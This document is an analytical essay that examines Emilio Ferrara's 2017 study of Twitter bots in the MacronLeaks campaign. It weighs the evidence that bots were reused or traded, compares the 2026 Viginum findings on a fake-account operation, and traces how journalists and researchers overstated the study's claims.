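The accounts' long silence arguably counts against a market as well. Someone who rents out bots loses money while they sit idle, and these could have been used that winter in other campaigns, including the March 2017 Dutch election, which had a prominent far-right candidate. An activist who cared about only a few contests would have left the accounts idle between them. Ferrara could reply that a careful dealer would rest accounts to avoid attention, or might simply have had no buyers. Both are possible, but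 if the theory allows for these explanations, almost any pattern of activity would fit it.

The interview's best evidence for a sale is that some of the accounts started tweeting in French. The change of language might mean a new owner, but pro-Trump forums had been teaching Americans to pass as French, and a bot can post text its operator copied from somebody else. A sale would be a much better explanation if many accounts had all changed their language, name and posting software at the same time. Twitter attached the name of the posting software to every tweet, so Ferrara could have looked for this pattern in his saved tweets.

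VICE also mentions that some pro-Trump bots switched to advertising Obama merchandise after the election, which suggests that their operators were motivated by money. The MacronLeaks accounts lack this kind of ideological mismatch. But the article does not connect the merchandise bots to the accounts in Ferrara's study, and an operator can earn money from advertising without selling or renting out the accounts.

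The names of some flagged accounts suggest that a hobbyist created them. Ferrara gives four of the "2020" names in full: gunbuster2020, dixneuf2020, bluecanti2020 and shogouki2020. Gunbuster, Dix-Neuf, Canti and Shogouki are all robots in Japanese animated series. Ferrara describes the "2020" names as randomly generated, but somebody who likes these cartoons chose these four, probably for a set of accounts they meant to keep. A dealer could also have chosen such names, and Ferrara does not say that these accounts were among the reused ones.

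Ferrara credits two earlier works on Twitter during crises with "similar suggestions" that operators reuse bots: one by Kate Starbird and colleagues (2014), on misinformation after the Boston Marathon bombing, and one by Nied and colleagues (2017), on communities and botnets that spread alternative narratives of crisis events. He does not explain what either found. If bots move from one crisis to another, reuse in elections is more plausible, but the question of who owned them remains.

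### Evidence for a trade in fake accounts

Commercial services for fakery existed. Ferrara cites a 2013 Business Insider article on Twitter bots and fake accounts when he raises the idea of a market. His results also include a possible sign of this business. The flagged account @jewishhotjean went from 46 followers to 14,033 in less than two weeks, although humans had retweeted it only 39 times. @sebasqien went from 31 to 6,633 with 38 retweets.

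Ferrara takes this to mean that joining a disinformation campaign is a good way to become visible. It seems more likely that somebody bought the followers, or that the accounts followed thousands of others that automatically follow back, which is how he explains the growth of @Yhesum. If somebody bought them, at least one MacronLeaks operator was a customer of the fake-account trade. But only buying old accounts, rather than followers for new ones, would support his theory.

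An operator may also have little reason to buy old bots. In his later overview, Ferrara writes that bots had become easy to make with free code and ready-made tools that sometimes required no programming. Old accounts might still be worth buying if Twitter treated new ones with more suspicion. But many bots may last for only one campaign. In *The Public Accountability of Social Platforms*, Bastos and Mercea review their study of 13,493 bot-like accounts that tweeted about Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and then disappeared from Twitter. Nobody could reuse accounts that Twitter or the operators had deleted, but operators could have reused any they had merely renamed.

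### A documented case from 2026

Much better evidence of reuse comes from the French municipal elections of March 2026. Before the vote, fake websites and social media accounts attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise and three of its candidates. One site carried a fake blog in which a supposed former colleague accused a candidate of rape. Viginum, the French state agency that detects foreign digital interference, named the operation Rokh Solis and published a report on it in June 2026. It was one of four foreign operations that the agency found in those elections. According to IRIS (2026), a French think tank, both state and non-state actors were behind the four.

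Viginum identified at least 39 fake Facebook accounts that shared the attacks in Facebook groups. They had common French names, and those still online had AI-generated profile pictures. On 7 September 2025, 23 of them joined the same right-wing French group. In October some joined American groups, including one for the New York neighbourhood of Woodhaven, and two shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, who was running for mayor of New York. Viginum concludes that some of the accounts seem to have been used for that election before the French one.

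The agency could follow individual accounts through these changes. "Amélie Charpentier", one of the accounts that joined the Woodhaven group, became "Shirel Matana" in March 2026 and gave its location as a city in Israel. Another, "Manon Berger", took the name of a banned French Islamist group so the operators could pretend the group supported the party they were attacking.

Viginum also found 48 similar accounts promoting the government of Angola, and suspects that one operator ran both these and the French set. Accounts from the French set had liked some of the Angolan accounts' posts. One of the 48 had previously had a French name, and some had commented in French on official Angolan announcements, apparently by mistake. A single operator's political sympathies could explain the activity in New York and France, since Cuomo's main opponent, Zohran Mamdani, and the French candidates were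 all prominent critics of Israel, just as they could explain support for both Trump and Le Pen. But an operator motivated by Israel would have no obvious reason to promote Angola's ruling party, so paid work is a more natural explanation.

Viginum thinks an Israeli company, BlackCore, was probably behind the French campaigns, but says it cannot yet establish the operators' exact role. It also suspects the company of interfering in elections in Scotland and of operating in Togo, according to Reuters' *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes* (2026). If the suspicions are correct, BlackCore's business is close to the market Ferrara imagined, except that the company would be selling campaigns and keeping the accounts.

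The BlackCore case makes Ferrara's general idea more plausible, but it provides little evidence about the accounts he studied. It happened nine years later on a different platform, and nothing connects BlackCore to MacronLeaks. It also weakens one argument for a sale in 2017, because the Facebook accounts seem to have changed names, languages and countries while staying with one operator. Some of the accounts that attacked Macron could likewise have started tweeting in French without being sold.

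## How the paper was received

Journalists gave more attention to Ferrara's claim about reused bots than to anything else in his paper, although it is one of the paper's weakest parts. Ferrara posted the preprint on 1 July 2017. VICE ran its article on 6 July and other outlets followed within days, a month before First Monday published the paper. VICE told its readers that the paper was still under peer review.

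### From "some" to "one in five"

In the preprint, Ferrara writes that "some" of the flagged accounts had supported the alt-right in November 2016, gone silent and come back. VICE, which interviewed him, wrote that "many Trump bots" had done this, and Ferrara himself wrote "many bot accounts" in a short summary of the published paper, which another website reposted. In the paper he "advanced the hypothesis" of a black market, but in the summary he writes that the accounts' behaviour "corroborates a recent hypothesis" about one. If he means his own hypothesis, this is circular, because that behaviour gave him the idea.

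VentureBeat, a technology news site, seems to have been the first outlet to quantify the reuse, reporting on 11 July that "almost 20 percent" of the bots spreading propaganda against Macron had been used to support Trump the year before. ThinkProgress' *Black-market bots, duped humans are responsible for derailing elections with fake news* credited VentureBeat and gave the figure as "about one in five". The blog Democracy Gone Astray (2017) had reposted the ThinkProgress article by 18 July, and the science news site ZME Science put "one in five" in its headline.

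Ferrara reports no such figure. It probably comes from the 18 percent of participants he flagged as bots, though VentureBeat does not explain where it got the number. Ferrara gives the 18 percent in the same sentence as a comparison with the 2016 US election, in which, he says, bots made up about 15 percent of users and posted about 20 percent of the tweets. A quick reader could easily take that sentence to be about bots active in both elections. The mistake matters because a fifth of the flagged accounts would be about 3,700, while Ferrara later spoke of several hundred.

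ZME Science seems to have worked largely from the other two articles. It repeats ThinkProgress's description of the leak as "falsified and doctored documents, photos, and correspondence", which contradicts Ferrara's account of the files. Like VentureBeat, it says Twitter deleted four of the fifteen most active bots, but Ferrara writes that their owners had deleted them.

ZME Science also made its own mistake, reporting that "some 350,000 accounts were bots wholly dedicated to the MacronLeaks". The corpus had about 350,000 tweets from fewer than 100,000 accounts, and Ferrara flagged 18,324 of those accounts as bots. Together, the site's two errors imply that 70,000 bots were active in both elections, roughly a hundred times Ferrara's later figure.

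| Outlet | How many bots were reused | The black market | Outside comment on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE | "Many" | There "may be" one | Ben Nimmo; Twitter pointed to its policy on bots |
| VentureBeat | "Almost 20 percent" | Quotes Ferrara's "possible existence" | None |
| ThinkProgress | "About one in five" | Quotes "possible existence", but has "black-market bots" in the headline | None, only an older remark by Nimmo about Russia |
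| ZME Science | "About one in five" | There "might be" one | None |

All four outlets described the black market as a possibility, as Ferrara had. They were less careful about the reuse of bots, which he had stated as fact without counting the reused accounts. The three outlets that relied on the preprint and each other also left out Nimmo's objection, already published by VICE, that one politically motivated actor could have run the bots both times.

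### "Derailing elections" or limited influence

Ferrara's reposted summary ends with a list of fourteen news stories about the paper. The list starts with ZME Science's "one in five" headline and doesn't correct it. At least ten of the fourteen headlines are about pro-Trump bots appearing in the French election, including those from The Verge, The Hill, France 24 and Le Monde. New York Magazine's headline is the closest to the evidence, with "a Bit of Overlap" between the two sets of bots. Slate's French edition led with the 18,000 bots instead.

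Headlines about the study varied in how much doubt they left, though they are a crude guide to coverage because editors often write them and have little room for caveats. VICE ended its headline with "Researcher Says", and The Hill wrote only that research "links" the two groups of bots. The headline of Owen (2017), *Fake news bots are so economical*, written for the journalism site Nieman Lab, treats both the reuse and its low cost as settled. Four days later, Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2017) recommended the VentureBeat article and highlighted the sentence containing "possible existence".

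None of the fourteen headlines mentions that the leak had little effect, or that its audience was largely English-speaking, which is the better-supported finding. In their 31 July announcement for the university, Blumenthal and Gersema focused instead on why MacronLeaks had so little influence in France. They mentioned the black market in one sentence, as something Ferrara "hypothesizes", and left out the claim that bots from the Trump campaign had reappeared. The version on USC's news site, *Why didn't Macron leaks carry more clout in the French presidential election?*, has the same emphasis.

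ThinkProgress's headline is hard to defend, because Ferrara studied one election and argued that the campaign had failed to affect it. In the article, ThinkProgress concedes that the documents "did little to sway French voters" and that the campaign mostly attracted people who could not vote. ThinkProgress also overstates the findings below the headline, where it writes that the study "proves" some of the same bots had become active again.

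Ferrara is partly responsible for the alarm. He writes that the burst of attention before the vote "could have potentially had disastrous effects", and in his introduction he warns that bots might "dominate the public discourse". VentureBeat and ZME Science quoted the warning. Journalists could find a story about a threat to democracy in the paper, along with an explanation of why this particular threat came to nothing.

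ThinkProgress and ZME Science also raised the possibility of Russian involvement, though Ferrara does not say who ran the bots. ThinkProgress wrote that the reuse confirmed patterns analysts had found in Russian activity, and cited Nimmo's older remark that Russian involvement is more likely when a subject matters to Moscow. ZME Science called the reappearance of the same bots "a pretty big smoking gun", but added that certainty about who is behind such things is almost impossible. The reuse of a bot is not evidence that any particular country was involved, and these accounts had promoted a movement with plenty of American supporters.

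### How researchers used the study

By July 2026, people had downloaded the paper from SSRN 1,651 times and viewed its abstract there 7,984 times. These figures exclude readers of the journal and other online copies, but they suggest that many people saw only the abstract, where Ferrara gives no number for the reused bots and describes a black market as possible.

Some researchers cited the study without Ferrara's caution. In *Engineering victory and defeat*, a conference paper on bots in the French election, Frame and Brachotte (2018) cite him when they write that earlier research has "even shown" that the same automated accounts spread rumours against both Hillary Clinton and Macron. Ferrara does not say that the accounts spread rumours about Clinton. Frame and Brachotte also treat the finding as a source of the accusations that foreigners had infiltrated the French campaign.

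Their own project could have been a useful check on Ferrara's. They had about 50 million election tweets from five weeks in April and May 2017, three times as many as he had. In the abstract, they describe a plan to look for likely bots between the two rounds of voting but report no results.

Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, cite the study only as evidence that bots took part in the election, and they are inconsistent about how strong that evidence is. In their introduction, they write that researchers "documented" the use of bots to spread misinformation through MacronLeaks, and they misdate the French election to 2016. Later they list the study among those suggesting that "there may have been substantial Twitter bot activity". The second description is more accurate. The first is a little surprising in an article about how loosely academics, journalists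 and politicians talk about bots.

Policy writers have used the study too. Jeangène Vilmer cited it for its findings about the audience. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe published a summary that gets most of the paper right, including that only "some" of the bots had been active before the American election. But the summary overstates the claim about a market. It reports "some evidence of the existence of an online market", while Ferrara had promised "some evidence in support of the hypothesis" that such markets "may exist". France's official statement of 2025 on Russian hacking does not use the study.

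### Criticism of the press coverage

Kreil, the data journalist who had objected to Botometer's training data, also criticized the press coverage of this research. In a November 2019 talk, he argued that almost all media allegations that bots swayed elections went back to three research groups. The first was Ferrara's, together with Alessandro Flammini's at Indiana University. The second, at Oxford, counted an account as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with an election hashtag. The third, a group of economists mainly at Berkeley and Swansea, estimated that bots had moved the American result by 3.23 percentage points towards Trump.

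Kreil published the list of articles behind his claim. The USC Information Sciences Institute, where Ferrara worked, reported in 2017 that more than 100 media outlets had written about his work in a single month. If Kreil is right, the many newspaper articles repeating the same warning drew on very few independent studies.

The MacronLeaks coverage only partly fits his description. The Daily Beast had relied on Botometer, but Nimmo belonged to none of the three groups and had found bots on his own. Nimmo told VICE that Ferrara's work confirmed much of what he had suspected, and called the method "credible and accurate".

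One of Kreil's arguments against the research is misleading. He contrasts the Oxford group, which classed about 0.1 percent of accounts in the American election discussion as automated, with Ferrara's group, which found 14.4 percent, a share about 140 times as high. But Ferrara's group tested only the most active accounts, and the 14.4 percent is a share of those. The bots it reported would be about 0.26 percent of all the accounts in its data. The true share would be higher if some of the untested accounts were also bots, so the two results cannot be compared directly. Ferrara encouraged this misreading by writing in the MacronLeaks paper that roughly 15 percent of "the users involved in the Twitter conversation" were bots.

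Kreil does not mention the MacronLeaks paper. There seems to be no published critique of the paper itself, and no reply from Ferrara to doubts about the reuse claim. Nimmo's comment to VICE comes closest to a direct challenge, though he otherwise liked the study. The lack of a critique is only weak evidence that the reuse claim is sound, because critics had no list of reused accounts to check.

### Ferrara's later account

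Ferrara returned to MacronLeaks in his 2019 overview of bots in three elections, where he gives his rough count of the reused bots and still presents the black market only as a possibility. He is more careful there about why the leak failed. In the 2017 paper's list of contributions, he wrote that users' prior interests "reveal the reasons", but in the overview he offers the campaign's American focus as a hypothesis that explains its failure "in part".

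Ferrara describes the classifier less precisely in the overview than in the paper. He gives both its accuracy and its AUC-ROC as "above 80 percent", while the paper reports 92 and 89 percent. He also writes that he trained it on the same data as Botometer, but does not mention the second collection of examples.

The overview goes further than the paper on what the bots did. It adds an analysis with SentiStrength, a program that scores short texts from −4 (most negative) to +4 (most positive). On 6 and 7 May, people and bots together posted 300 to 400 tweets an hour that scored −3, and 10 to 50 that scored +3. Ferrara reasons that bots "significantly" drove the discussion at that time and opposed Macron, so he takes the negative tweets as a sign that the bots were running a smear campaign against him.

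The scores do not support this. Flagged accounts posted only about one in seven tweets in the MacronLeaks corpus, and Ferrara gives no figure for the wider election discussion. A negative score also does not show whom a tweet is attacking, so a Macron supporter furious about the leak would add to the total. Ferrara could have scored the flagged accounts separately, as he had for the American election, where he found that bots tweeting about Trump were unusually positive.
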